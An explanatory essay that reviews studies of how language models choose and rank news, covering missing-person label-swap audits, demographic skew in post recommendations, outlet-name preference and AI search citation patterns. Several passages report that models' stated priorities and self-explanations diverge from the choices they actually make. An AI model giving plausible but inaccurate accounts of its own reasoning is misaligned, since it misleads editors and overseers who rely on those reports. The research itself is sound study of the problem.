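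Yet across Cyclone Idai and two hurricanes, the models' reports contained only 5 to 11 percent of the figures that relief organizations published on the same day. Like Mr. Gates, the models could only pick from what reached them, and most of those figures weren't in the social media posts. Different priorities could not have put them in the reports. Checking the reports against a list of topics would not have revealed that the figures were missing.

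*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) tested models on another humanitarian task, sorting interview material into categories that an expert had defined in advance. The best models agreed with two expert coders 87 to 93 percent of the time. Recognizing that someone mentioned a water shortage is easier than deciding whether the shortage was the most important thing they mentioned. Experts also differ on importance. For *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (2025), three experts rated questions that a model had written about two natural disasters and a conflict. Their agreement on which questions were relevant, important and urgent was only fair to moderate, and it was lowest for urgency.

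Some expert panels look for issues that have barely begun to get attention. For *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (2026), 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers scored 96 issues, discussed the top 35 at a workshop and chose 15. An issue qualified only if conservationists didn't yet know much about it. A model that learned from existing writing is probably at a disadvantage here, because people have written less about little-known issues. In *Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology*, from September 2026, five models listed and ranked the risks of using AI in a branch of lung medicine. The study treats their lists as hypotheses about what people are already discussing. An expert panel could start from these lists, but they don't show how often the problems occur.

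Researchers have also compared the research priorities of expert panels and chatbots. The first comparison, in 2024, concerned pandemic preparedness, according to *Ideometrics*. The designs of these studies can make the results hard to interpret. In *WHO global research priorities for traditional, complementary, and integrative (TCI) medicine*, from November 2025, experts scored 157 research ideas, while ChatGPT, Claude and Grok received a one-sentence request for a top ten. If a chatbot's list omits an idea the experts favored, the chatbot may have ranked it low or never considered it. Giving the models the same 157 ideas would have shown which.

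### Asking a model for its criteria

GPT-4o's ratings resembled the experts' much more than its summaries did, so an editor who only asked about its priorities would have overestimated how closely its summaries matched the experts' priorities. Across the models that Trienes and colleagues tested, the correlation between stated and observed priorities averaged 0.33 and was highest for GPT-4o-mini, at 0.56.

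Part of the mismatch is noise. When the researchers shuffled the questions and asked again, the models' new ratings correlated with their earlier ones at only 0.45 on average. GPT-4o was more consistent, at 0.76. Noise in two measures limits how strongly they can correlate, and for GPT-4o's ratings and summaries the limit is about √(0.76 × 0.98), or 0.86. The actual correlation was 0.50, so most of the mismatch has some other cause.

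The wording of the prompt may be one reason the model's ratings didn't closely match its summaries. Trienes and colleagues call the ratings introspection, but they asked the model to imagine being an expert writing for a typical reader, not to report what its own summaries usually contain. The ratings could therefore be a sensible account of good summaries in general. Either way, they would mislead someone trying to predict what the model's summaries would leave out.

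A model's training data is full of journalists explaining that they consider impact and timeliness, so the model can write a convincing explanation of that kind regardless of what affected its choice. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) notes that such explanations are often plausible but may have nothing to do with the computation that led to the decision. The list of signals that Walter, the agent behind Alaska News, gave in its interview is therefore only weak evidence of what affects its judgments.

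Even so, models can report some of their criteria. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on the choices of 100 imaginary customers. One, called Macbeth, always chose between two condos that differed in five features, including size and ceiling height. Randomly drawn weights for these features determined Macbeth's choices, but the training examples never included the weights. After 50 examples per customer, the model chose much as the customers did. The researchers then asked the model how heavily it was weighing each feature and compared its answers with the weights that best explained its choices.

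The correlation was 0.54. GPT-4o without this training scored 0.10, so common sense about condos can't explain the result. Further training on correct reports raised the correlation to 0.74 for customers whose weights weren't among those reports. It also raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for new customers, for whom the model had learned no weights and had to rely on its own assumptions. The highest correlation researchers have found for people is about 0.80, which isn't much better.

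This shows that a model's account of itself can contain real information, but the test was easier than reporting on news judgment because the researchers gave the model a complete list of the five features that could matter. Nobody has such a list for news stories. A model might accurately report how it weighs scale against impact but never mention the effect of the outlet's name or the story's place in the prompt, because the question didn't include them.

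The gap between stated and observed priorities also depends on how researchers measure it. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with the choices they made in 3,000 moral dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick one value from every pair, the correlation between its ranking and its choices was about 0.2. When it could also answer that two values were equal or that it depended, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because only its clearer preferences counted. But when the dilemmas also allowed such answers, many models gave them so often that the correlation fell to around zero or below. Another way of asking could therefore have produced a figure quite different from the 0.33 from the summaries.

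Mahajan and colleagues also tried putting each model's stated ranking into its system prompt before the dilemmas. This didn't reliably make the models' choices match their rankings, and for many models, including the Claude family, it made the match worse. They cite earlier work in which the same technique helped considerably with three values and only slightly with six. Moral dilemmas differ greatly from news judgments, but the result gives newsrooms reason to doubt that a model will follow a long list of priorities pasted into its prompt.

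A model's explanations can still help a developer who tests them. Diakopoulos asked GPT to explain its newsworthiness ratings and compared its reasons with the journalists'. GPT seemed to put less weight than the journalists did on whether a general audience could understand the research, so he doubled the weight of that criterion in the prompt, and the ratings moved closer to theirs. Hagar and colleagues reused his criteria and the doubled weight in 2025, but the reporter on that beat turned out to care more about concrete detail.

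## Whose idea of importance shows in the choices?

If a chatbot's morning list puts a flood in Germany above a deadlier one in Bangladesh, the list alone doesn't show whose idea of importance it reflects. Journalists may have written far more about German floods in the text the model learned from. The people who rated its answers during post-training may have preferred news about places they knew. The operator's system prompt may ask for European stories, or the user's wording may have suggested an interest in Europe.

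To tell these origins apart, a researcher has to change one of them and keep the others fixed.

| Possible origin | What to vary | Sign that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The base model, with the same post-training | Models built on the same base choose alike |
| Post-training | The ratings, rules or example answers, with the same base model | Copies of one base model choose differently |
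| Operator's instructions | The system prompt | The choice changes with the prompt |
| User's wording | The question | The choice changes with the question |

Anyone can reword a prompt, but experiments on training need base models, which have been through the first stage of training but not post-training. The companies behind the leading chatbots seldom release theirs, so researchers use smaller open models. The main experiments of this kind have tested opinions and habits of reasoning rather than news judgment.

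### Training text or post-training?

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained separate versions of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each model's own set of example answers and on the other's. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number sway an estimate. Models that shared a base had more similar biases than models that shared example answers. This suggests that the biases come mainly from the first stage of training, although the two base models differ in design as well as in the text they learned from.

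In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models about topics such as immigration at intervals during post-training, and found that the training had a large effect on the models' answers. A small Llama 3 model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally, with most of the change in the first tenth of the training. The same base model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, became barely more neutral but 15 points more likely to support immigration. Later training on pairs of answers that people had ranked changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions.

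The two results are compatible because a habit of reasoning and an opinion on immigration can have different origins. A sense of which events matter could resemble either one in its origin.

The two stages also interact. Post-training often uses a reward model, a program that learns from people's ratings how to score answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same ratings, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. For the question of what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version scored forms of "Love" highest, while the Llama version scored forms of "Freedom" highest. The same ratings produced different standards because the base models already favored different values.

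Even base models may show the effects of post-training. According to *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), the developers of Qwen2.5 used earlier post-trained models to filter its training text and to write some of it. A base model's preference may therefore come from raters, through an older model.

In the same study, base models almost never followed misleading cues, such as an answer the user had suggested, but post-trained models often did. If the same is true of news, someone who asks "Isn't the rail strike the big story today?" may get a yes partly because of post-training.

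### Twenty missing people

The journalist Gwen Ifill coined "missing white woman syndrome" for the heavy coverage of young, middle-class white women who disappear. In 2021, the American media covered Gabby Petito's disappearance intensely and gave much less attention to Daniel Robinson, a Black man who had gone missing earlier that year. A model that copied past coverage would presumably favor white victims too.

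Long, McCray and colleagues tested this in *Exploring the News Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) with eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek Chat V3. Each model played an assignment editor at a newspaper in Charlotte, Minneapolis or Phoenix. It received 20 fictional missing-person cases from a pool of 40 and had to return only the case numbers of the few that most deserved a reporter's time. The software assigned race and gender at random, so the same disappearance could involve a Black man in one trial and a white woman in the next. This is a label-swap test, an audit that changes one attribute of an item and checks whether the selection changes.

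When the cases stated the person's race, seven of the eight models chose people labeled "Black" more often than people labeled "white". GPT-4o did so by about two to one. The exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, chose the two groups equally often. In trials with four groups, the models usually chose Black people most often, then Latino, white and Asian people.

The researchers then replaced the labels with names that Americans associate with a particular group, and most of the gap disappeared. Only GPT-4o and Mistral Large still had a statistically clear preference for Black people. Llama 3.1 had one of the strongest preferences with labels, but with names it very slightly favored white people. When the cases included both names and labels, the preference for Black people returned.

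The models differed widely on age. Children made up about 75 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices and about 25 percent of o3-mini's. People aged 65 or over made up about 15 percent of Claude's choices, while GPT-4o almost never chose them. Hints of foul play, a common feature of famous cases, made little difference to any model's choices.

Simply copying past coverage can't explain a preference opposite to the one in that coverage. Even when only names were given, white people had no clear advantage. The one result that resembles past coverage is that about 60 percent of the people chosen were female. Long and colleagues note that an editor could defend this on the grounds that women may face greater danger.

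They suggest that post-training overcorrected for historical bias. This is a conjecture, because they didn't compare any model with its base version, and they also offer other explanations. The training text includes public discussion of racial disparities, so a model could have learned that missing Black people deserve more coverage. Or the models may associate the labels with poverty and therefore with danger. Llama 3.1 would allow a direct test, since Meta also released the base version. If the preference appeared only after post-training, the conjecture would be much stronger. Giving the same cases to human editors would also help, since their choices today may differ from past coverage.

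Research on other tasks makes overcorrection plausible. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback. The newer model's open statements about African Americans were much more favorable, but the stereotypes it attached to African American dialect had not improved. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) found a similar split in 19 models. All 19 were more likely to call a person hireable if they had a Black name rather than a white one. But when the same text was in African American dialect instead of standard English, all 19 were less likely to call its author hireable, by 31 percentage points on average. Törnberg also suspects that developers corrected the kind of bias outsiders test most often, but has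 no before-and-after comparison either.

Törnberg's results show that models, including GPT-4o, can react to the race that a name suggests. An inability to infer race from names therefore does not explain why names had a small effect in the missing-person test.

A racial label doesn't have the same effect in every task. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) had six small models rate how well jobs suited candidates. Job ads with phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of candidates labeled as nonwhite, mainly because of the labels. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), neither labels nor names had a statistically significant effect on how models assessed patients' pain or recommended strong opioids, although the samples were too small to detect slight effects. The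 preference for Black people in the missing-person test may therefore be specific to that kind of decision.

The operator's instructions seem to explain less of it. Long and colleagues tried many versions of their prompt and got nearly identical results. For a poster that accompanied the paper and included newer models, they compared the effects of telling models to treat people equally, to promote social justice or to follow journalistic principles. The instructions changed the size of the bias, but most models still preferred Black victims.

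### Choosing posts without knowing who wrote them

A model's selections can favor some groups even when it knows nothing about the people involved. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 posts on X by 1,000 people who had answered a survey about their age, politics and other characteristics. GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose ten posts from every batch of 100. In the simplest version, the models received only the text of the posts and the opening instruction "Rank these posts."

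Under that instruction, the share of posts about news and social concerns was 27.6 percentage points higher among the selected posts than among the rejected ones. Such posts made up 34.7 percent of all posts, so they must have made up about 60 percent of the selected posts and about 32 percent of the rejected ones. Across instructions, the models also tended to favor longer, more negative and more opinionated posts.

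These preferences affected whose posts the models selected. Averaged over the instructions, the models over-represented authors aged 65 or over by 3.5 points and under-represented those aged 25 to 34 by 2.7. Left-leaning authors gained 3.8 points and right-leaning ones 2.6, while centrists lost 4.9.

A model that favors news can favor older people without any information about age. News and social concerns accounted for 48.7 percent of the posts by people aged 65 or over but only 15.3 percent of those by people aged 18 to 24. The figures for "Rank these posts" imply that a news post had about a 17 percent chance of selection and any other post about 6 percent. If only the topic mattered, a post by someone in the oldest group would have an 11.5 percent chance and one by someone in the youngest group 7.9 percent.

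Topic explains only part of the pattern. When Pagan and colleagues controlled for topic, length, tone and similar features, the typical link between a demographic group and selection shrank by about a third, and most links remained statistically significant. The preference for left-leaning authors was still clear in all three models, but the result for right-leaning authors was no longer significant in any of them. The models were presumably also responding to something in the writing that the researchers hadn't measured.

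Changing the stated objective changed the skew considerably. The figures below are in percentage points, and the models again saw only the text.

| The model had to recommend posts that … | Average skew across all groups | Change in centrists' share |
|---|---|---|
| would be most popular | 1.0 to 1.4 | −2.3 |
| would get the most likes, shares and comments | 1.0 to 1.4 | −2.7 |
| are most informative and educational | 2.6 | −7.8 |
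| are thought-provoking or would start a debate | 3.1 | −7.9 |

An operator who wants serious news would probably ask for informative posts, and that instruction disadvantaged centrists almost as much as asking for debate did. Some skews changed direction with the instruction. Older authors were slightly under-represented when the operator asked for popular posts (−1.7) and strongly over-represented when the operator asked for debate (+11.5). Men had almost no advantage with the popularity instruction and an 11.5-point advantage with the debate instruction. None of the instructions removed the skews altogether.

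When the researchers added likes, reposts and follower counts, the models used them, and most of the skews grew. Revealing the race, age, politics and other characteristics of each post's author then changed little. Labels had mattered far more in the missing-person test, perhaps because a reporter's choice of victim is closely associated with race. A hundred posts on different subjects give a model many other reasons to prefer one over another.

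An earlier audit, *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026), also found that models over-represented left-leaning authors on X, even though right-leaning authors were the largest group in that collection. But it used other language models to guess the authors' politics from their profiles and posts. The later study avoids this problem because the posts' authors reported their own politics, although only 10 percent placed themselves on the right and the group was older than X's users in general.

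The prompt consisted of "Rank these posts" and a request for the most relevant ones. It didn't mention news, so the models' strong preference for news probably came from training. The experiment can't show which stage of training produced this preference, because all three models had already been through post-training. It also tested posts rather than events, so it doesn't show which of two news stories the models would rank first.

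### Which journalists does GPT-4o resemble?

*Going with the Mainstream* (Kang, Vos and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's answers to 39 questions from the Worlds of Journalism Study, an international survey of journalists, with those of 3,677 journalists in the United States, Britain and Germany. The questions cover journalists' role in society, their ethics and their beliefs about truth. One is about how important it is to scrutinize political leaders.

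They used the Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, one set of answers would have to move along the five-point scale to match the other. Suppose GPT-4o always answers 4, while half of a group of journalists answer 3 and the other half 5. Every answer has to move one point out of a possible four, so the distance is 0.25 and the similarity is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Overall, GPT-4o's answers were closest to those of journalists who were politically centrist, worked full-time, had a bachelor's degree or worked for employers with a background in television. They were further from those of right-leaning journalists, part-timers and people without a degree. Of the three countries, Germany was the closest match. Similarity often differed only slightly by political leaning. In Britain, for example, it was 0.80 for left-leaning journalists, 0.77 for centrists and 0.75 for right-leaning ones.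 The differences were larger on some questions, such as whether things are "either true or false", where GPT-4o's similarity was 0.93 to German centrists and 0.80 to right-leaning Germans.

The measure also favors groups whose members agree with each other. In the example above, the journalists' average answer is the same as GPT-4o's, but the similarity is only 0.75 because the journalists disagree with each other. GPT-4o gave much the same answers each time, so a group with equally uniform views would look more like it. This could explain some of GPT-4o's resemblance to centrists and Germans.

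GPT-4o's answers are only stated priorities, and Kang and colleagues don't claim that it would select news as a German centrist would. The study is still useful evidence about whose professional values a model expresses, particularly because rewording the prompt made little difference. GPT-4o also gave very similar answers to the German and English versions of the questions.

### Countries and languages

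Models learn from news that already covers some countries much more than others. Eisensee and Strömberg measured an extreme example, American television's neglect of African disasters. *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026) compared German news with disaster databases and found that the news overrepresented landslides in Europe and in rich countries and underrepresented those in Southeast Asia. A model could learn this pattern without anyone intending it.

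There is some evidence that models favor rich countries in other ways. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) review research in which models rated places in richer countries as more attractive. They also cite a study in which models mentioned American people, places and products more often than those of any other country, even when answering questions in other languages.

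Their own experiment examined the sources behind answers about 1,901 events from nine Latin American countries, using three search engines and four language models (GPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok). For local users asking in their own language, only 41.3 percent of the news that the search engines returned was domestic, and the language models' share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. The models also drew on a less diverse set of news sources. For tourists and other foreign users, the difference in domestic news was inconsistent.

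Someone in Peru who asks a chatbot about a Peruvian strike may therefore get an account that relies more on foreign reporting. But the researchers chose the events, so the experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot would include the strike in a list of the day's news.

The language of a question can also affect which sources a model cites. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that when models answered questions in Hindi, they cited the English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi-language news outlet. The models wrote and reasoned well in Hindi, so the problem lay in the search for sources, which a developer could fix without retraining the model.

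A model's country of origin may also matter. In *Geopolitical Parallax* (2025), Chinese and Western models judged the same kinds of political news. The Chinese models put more emphasis on how new and descriptive the information was, while the Western ones gave higher scores for subjectivity, fluency and presentation. A service that ranks stories by novelty might therefore get a different order if it switched to a model from another country.

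These studies leave open how much a model discounts an event because of where it happened. A label-swap test could measure this by setting the same flood in Bavaria and then in Bihar, with the same number of deaths and people displaced, and asking the model to rank each version among other stories. The results would need a human baseline, and *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) offers a method for producing one. It calculates the average number of stories that one country's media publish about each disaster or terrorist attack in another country, and relates these averages to 47 characteristics of the countries. Applying the same analysis to a model's selections would show whether the model reduces, copies or enlarges the gaps in human coverage.

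### One standard for many newsrooms

When several newsrooms use the same model, their mistakes are no longer independent. Suppose ten editors each have a 30 percent chance of overlooking an important story. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten overlook it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If all ten newsrooms follow one model with the same 30 percent error rate, the chance that they all overlook it is 30 percent. In practice, editors read each other's papers and newsrooms adjust a model's suggestions, so the difference is smaller, but it could still be large.

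Using models from different companies helps only if the models disagree. Seven models from American, French and Chinese companies shared the preference for people labeled "Black", and all three models in the experiment with posts preferred news. Models also tend to keep similar information when they summarize. They learn from much of the same text, and sometimes from each other's output. The WildChat conversations were with GPT-3.5, and Bhatia and colleagues think that models trained on them became more neutral because GPT-3.5 tended to give neutral answers.

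Newsrooms shared standards of importance before language models. Mr. Gates and the "passive" editors in Wisconsin largely followed the wire. But editors who received the same agency copy could each lead with a different story, whereas a model can now make that choice for them. A developer can also change the standard for every customer at once by updating the model.

If newspapers have neglected missing Black people for decades, a common standard set by models that favor them might correct part of the imbalance in many places at once. An editor might well choose that policy, but should know about it. A common standard would also spread a harmful preference just as quickly. Kang and colleagues repeat other researchers' warning about a "monoculture" in which a single mainstream view crowds out the rest. The views of part-time journalists, right-leaning journalists and journalists without a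 degree could become rarer, since GPT-4o resembles these groups less closely.

Operators can create some variety by writing different instructions, as the results for popular and informative posts show, but some preferences respond more than others. In the earlier audit by Pagan and colleagues, the instructions changed the models' preference for long words four times as much as they changed the political skew. A second model is also more useful for some choices than for others. A newsroom that added o3-mini to Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have received very different advice about missing children, but both models would still have favored the cases labeled "Black".

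## Does a model judge the story or the outlet that tells it?

Changing the newspaper named above a story can change a model's choice, just as changing a racial label changed which missing-person case a model would send a reporter to cover. Source preference is a model's tendency to favor an item because of the outlet named on it, even when the content is the same. A news service that uses a model with this preference may pass over a sound report from an unfamiliar paper, and if no other outlet covered the event, the service's readers won't hear about it.

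### One story under two names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) measured source preference by having 12 mostly small models from six developers act as news editors. Each model received two articles on the same topic, such as a Chicago concert cut short by rain. ChatGPT wrote both from the same brief, so they contained much the same news in different words. The researchers added an outlet's name to each article and asked the model which article it would publish, based on journalistic standards.

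The study compared 60 outlets, 20 each from the left, the right and the center, in every possible pair. A model that judged only the articles would choose each outlet about 50 percent of the time, while one that followed a fixed ranking of outlets would always choose the top outlet and never the bottom one. The standard deviation of the 60 outlets' selection rates therefore measures how strongly a model prefers some outlets to others. It is 0 if outlet names have no effect on the choice and about 29.5 if they alone determine it.

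The researchers also asked the models directly which of two outlets had higher standards, without showing them any articles. The results for eight of the models were:

| Model | Choosing between articles | Judging the outlets directly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.1 | 28.7 |
| Phi-4 | 19.6 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.0 | 28.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 18.1 | 29.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| Mistral Nemo | 10.3 | 28.8 |
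| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7.6 | 27.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 4.1 | 21.3 |

The outlets' win rates had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, so an outlet one standard deviation above the average won 68 percent of its comparisons, although its articles were no better than the others. All 12 models had weaker preferences among a second set of outlets, from the United States, Europe and China.

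Khan and colleagues conclude that larger models have stronger preferences. That is true of the Llama and Qwen models, but GPT-4.1 Nano had stronger preferences than the larger GPT-4.1 Mini, and Ministral 8B had stronger ones than the larger Mistral Nemo. Post-training also matters. The DeepSeek model in the last row has the same base as Llama 3.1 8B but different post-training, and its preferences were far weaker.

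The models with strong preferences ranked the outlets in similar orders, generally with left-leaning and centrist outlets above right-leaning ones. Khan and colleagues suggest this may be because the models were trained on overlapping text. They searched ten large text collections for documents that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared in many of these documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in fewer and ranked high, so frequent mentions don't explain the rankings. But the counts don't distinguish praise from complaints, so the models could still have learned the outlets' reputations from this text.

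The preference sometimes depended on how the outlet was named. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80 percent of the time under its full name but only 53 percent of the time under its handle on X. A more worrying possibility is that a fake account might benefit from the same preference if its name is close enough to a respected outlet's.

As the table shows, asking models directly about their preferences makes those preferences look stronger than they are in practice. The answers are also sometimes wrong about which outlets a model favors. When asked directly, GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favor outlets with fewer followers on X, but when it chose between articles it tended to favor those with more.

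### Real articles with the names switched

Real articles about the same event differ in content and style as well as in outlet. AllSides, an American news aggregator, presents articles from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet side by side. Khan and colleagues used its coverage of 3,855 events and had each model choose the best of the three articles on each event. They ran the test with the outlets' names hidden, with the names shown and with the names switched, so that a right-leaning outlet's article might appear under a left-leaning outlet's name.

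Most of the larger models chose fewer articles from right-leaning outlets, and showing the outlets' names widened the gap. When the researchers put the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet on a right-leaning outlet's article, the models often chose the article. The smallest models, whose preferences were weak, chose more evenly.

Outlets' names make it harder to interpret earlier findings that models favor left-leaning news. If a model picks an article from *The New York Times* over one from Breitbart, it may be responding to the article's politics, the quality of the writing or the outlet's name. A test that shows the names can't separate these explanations, so it may mistake a response to an outlet's reputation for a political preference.

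But outlet names don't explain every political skew. The models in the experiment by Pagan and colleagues over-represented left-leaning authors on X even when they were given only the text of the posts. Readers get the same skewed list whether the model prefers an outlet's politics or its name, so the difference matters mainly to developers, who can reduce a preference for names by removing them from the input.

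Telling the models to disregard the outlets' names had much less effect. Khan and colleagues added an instruction not to be "swayed by your preconceived notions about certain news sources" and to consider only the quality of the article. The instruction barely changed the models' choices, and in some cases it increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets.

Yet the models followed other instructions fairly well. In a separate test with sellers on Amazon, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 48.4 percent of the time without guidance and 70 percent of the time when told to look for a low price. A plausible explanation, which the experiment didn't test, is that ignoring a name is harder than comparing prices. The model can find the prices in the prompt, but the prompt doesn't show what its judgment would have been without the name, and the name may already have affected how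 it assesses the article's quality.

Hiding the names is more reliable, though an article's style, or a phrase such as "told the *Guardian*", may still reveal its outlet. Hiding them also removes information the model might need.

### When a name is good evidence

Human editors naturally trust some outlets more than others. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the models' preferences are desirable, but note that such preferences could help people find better journalism.

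Suppose one newspaper reports that a dam has failed and another reports that it is intact. On stories like this, the first paper is right 95 percent of the time and the second 80 percent, and their mistakes are independent. Only one can be right here, so the probability that it is the first paper is:

(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.83

A model with only the two reports should believe the first paper. But if both papers agree that the dam has failed, the failure is equally significant whichever paper reports it. An outlet's name is evidence about whether a story is true, and a service that uses it to judge importance confuses importance with truth. News Minimalist made a similar mistake when a low credibility rating for an unfamiliar outlet reduced the score of a serious medical story to nearly zero.

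The argument also depends on the model judging the outlet accurately. According to *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025), models classify popular and American outlets more accurately than small, new or foreign ones. They are therefore least accurate on the kind of outlet most likely to be the only one covering a local event.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used invented sources to test which sources models generally favor. They gave 13 open models two conflicting facts about a fictional person, building or event and measured how much the probability of an answer changed when they added sources. For example, if an answer's probability rises from 0.50 without sources to 0.62 when a government agency supports it and a newspaper supports the alternative, the model's preference for the agency over the newspaper is 0.12.

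Overall, the models favored information from government agencies most, then newspapers, and private individuals and social media users least. That ranking is reasonable for a question about someone's date of birth, but less so when a newspaper disputes the official death toll of a police operation, because the government has an interest in the answer. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations, though many widely read newspapers have been inaccurate.

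Simply repeating a less trusted source's claim could reverse the models' preference for the more trusted source. A model might therefore favor a rumor copied by several accounts over a single accurate report. Extra training reduced this effect by up to 79.2 percent while preserving at least 72.5 percent of the original preferences.

A careful reader also considers an outlet's expertise. Khan and colleagues found that models do this with scientific journals, choosing *The New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time when it appeared on medical papers but only 19 percent of the time on computer vision papers. The adjustment was smaller for news outlets, perhaps because most cover many subjects. A model might therefore prefer a famous national paper even on a town council story that the local paper knows better.

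### Four tools and the BBC

In these experiments, researchers chose the articles and the models read all of them. In a chatbot, a search system finds pages first, and some publishers have blocked that system or sold access to their pages. The links in an answer therefore depend on what the search system finds as well as on the model's preferences.

IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) audits ChatGPT, Google's Gemini chatbot, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. The think tank put 100 news queries to the tools and analyzed more than 2,500 links. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, adds that IPPR ran the test in October and November 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the queries, on subjects from politics to celebrities and sport. IPPR counted only links in the text of an answer, not those listed at the bottom.

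| Tool | Most-cited outlet | Answers that cited it | Its share of links to news outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | *The Guardian* | 58% | 27% |
| Gemini | *The Guardian* | 53% | 37% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 36% | 31% |
| AI Overviews | BBC | 52.5% | 41% |

ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, although it is Britain's most widely used news source. ChatGPT cited *The Telegraph* in 4 percent of its answers, GB News in 3 percent, *The Sun* in 1 percent and the *Daily Mail* in none. With 100 queries, these figures are too close to rank the four outlets, but the gap between any of them and the *Guardian* is far too large to be chance.

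Google produced an overview for only 61 of the queries, so the 52.5 percent figure represents 32 answers. A model also wrote the queries, and British users may ask about other things. IPPR itself warned that a tool's sources can change overnight.

### Blocked crawlers

Many publishers use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which pages not to collect. Crawlers can ignore the file. The BBC uses it to try to block AI companies' crawlers, and this works better with some of the four tools than with others.

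Publishers could opt out of Gemini without losing their place in Google Search, but at the time of the audit, opting out of AI Overviews would affect their place. Perplexity cited the BBC despite the block. The internet company Cloudflare had accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around such blocks. Perplexity responded that it respects robots.txt but works with outside crawlers, and that it had updated its agreements with them.

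The BBC was therefore missing from the Google product it could easily leave and was the top source in the one it couldn't. The block explains this pattern much better than a low opinion of the BBC does. The BBC also ranked high in the tests by Khan and colleagues.

According to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, an OpenAI spokesperson wrote that ChatGPT draws on "a broad range of publicly available sources" and respects the BBC's choice to keep its content out. This explains the BBC's absence, but not why the *Guardian* appeared more than 14 times as often as *The Telegraph*.

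*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that about 75 percent of the publishers in its sample blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. In *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026) followed 8,082 news and media sites for four years and compared sites that blocked Perplexity with those that hadn't, before and after each block. They estimated that blocking cut the visits a site received from Perplexity by 46 to 48 percent. About half the visits continued, which is consistent with Perplexity's links to the BBC.

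Sites with high ratings for accuracy made up 85 to 97 percent of the sites that blocked AI tools, depending on the tool, but only 54.5 percent of all the sites. Each publisher may have good reasons to protect its work, but together these blocks leave the tools with a less accurate supply of news.

Some of the lost visits went to similar publishers that were still available. When the traffic-weighted share of similar-sized sites blocking Perplexity rose by 10 percentage points, such a site got about 52 percent more visits from Perplexity. If ChatGPT works similarly, the BBC's absence may be one reason the *Guardian* appears so often.

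### Paid access

The *Guardian* also has an agreement under which OpenAI pays to use its journalism in short summaries and extracts, with credit. IPPR asks whether such payments affect how prominently outlets appear, and wants labels showing how tools choose their sources. Felix Simon of the Reuters Institute told Poynter (2024) that it wouldn't be surprising if ChatGPT's search mainly linked to OpenAI's partners, since this was probably part of the deals.

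But Gemini cited the *Guardian* almost as often as ChatGPT did. In March 2026, BuzzStream's *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?* listed the Associated Press as Google's only confirmed news partner, and found no links to the AP in Gemini's answers. Press Gazette reports that Google is secretive about pursuing licensing deals, so an undisclosed deal is possible. Still, the *Guardian* could probably come first without one, partly because it has no paywall, so a search system can read whole articles.

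BuzzStream, which sells software for publicity campaigns, found that OpenAI's partners received 28.5 percent of ChatGPT's links to news sites. Seven of the ten most-cited news sites across all the tools it studied were OpenAI partners, so OpenAI may have signed deals with outlets that were already prominent. BuzzStream argued that deals supply training data, whereas links come from live searches. That argument doesn't fit the *Guardian*'s agreement, which covers what ChatGPT displays.

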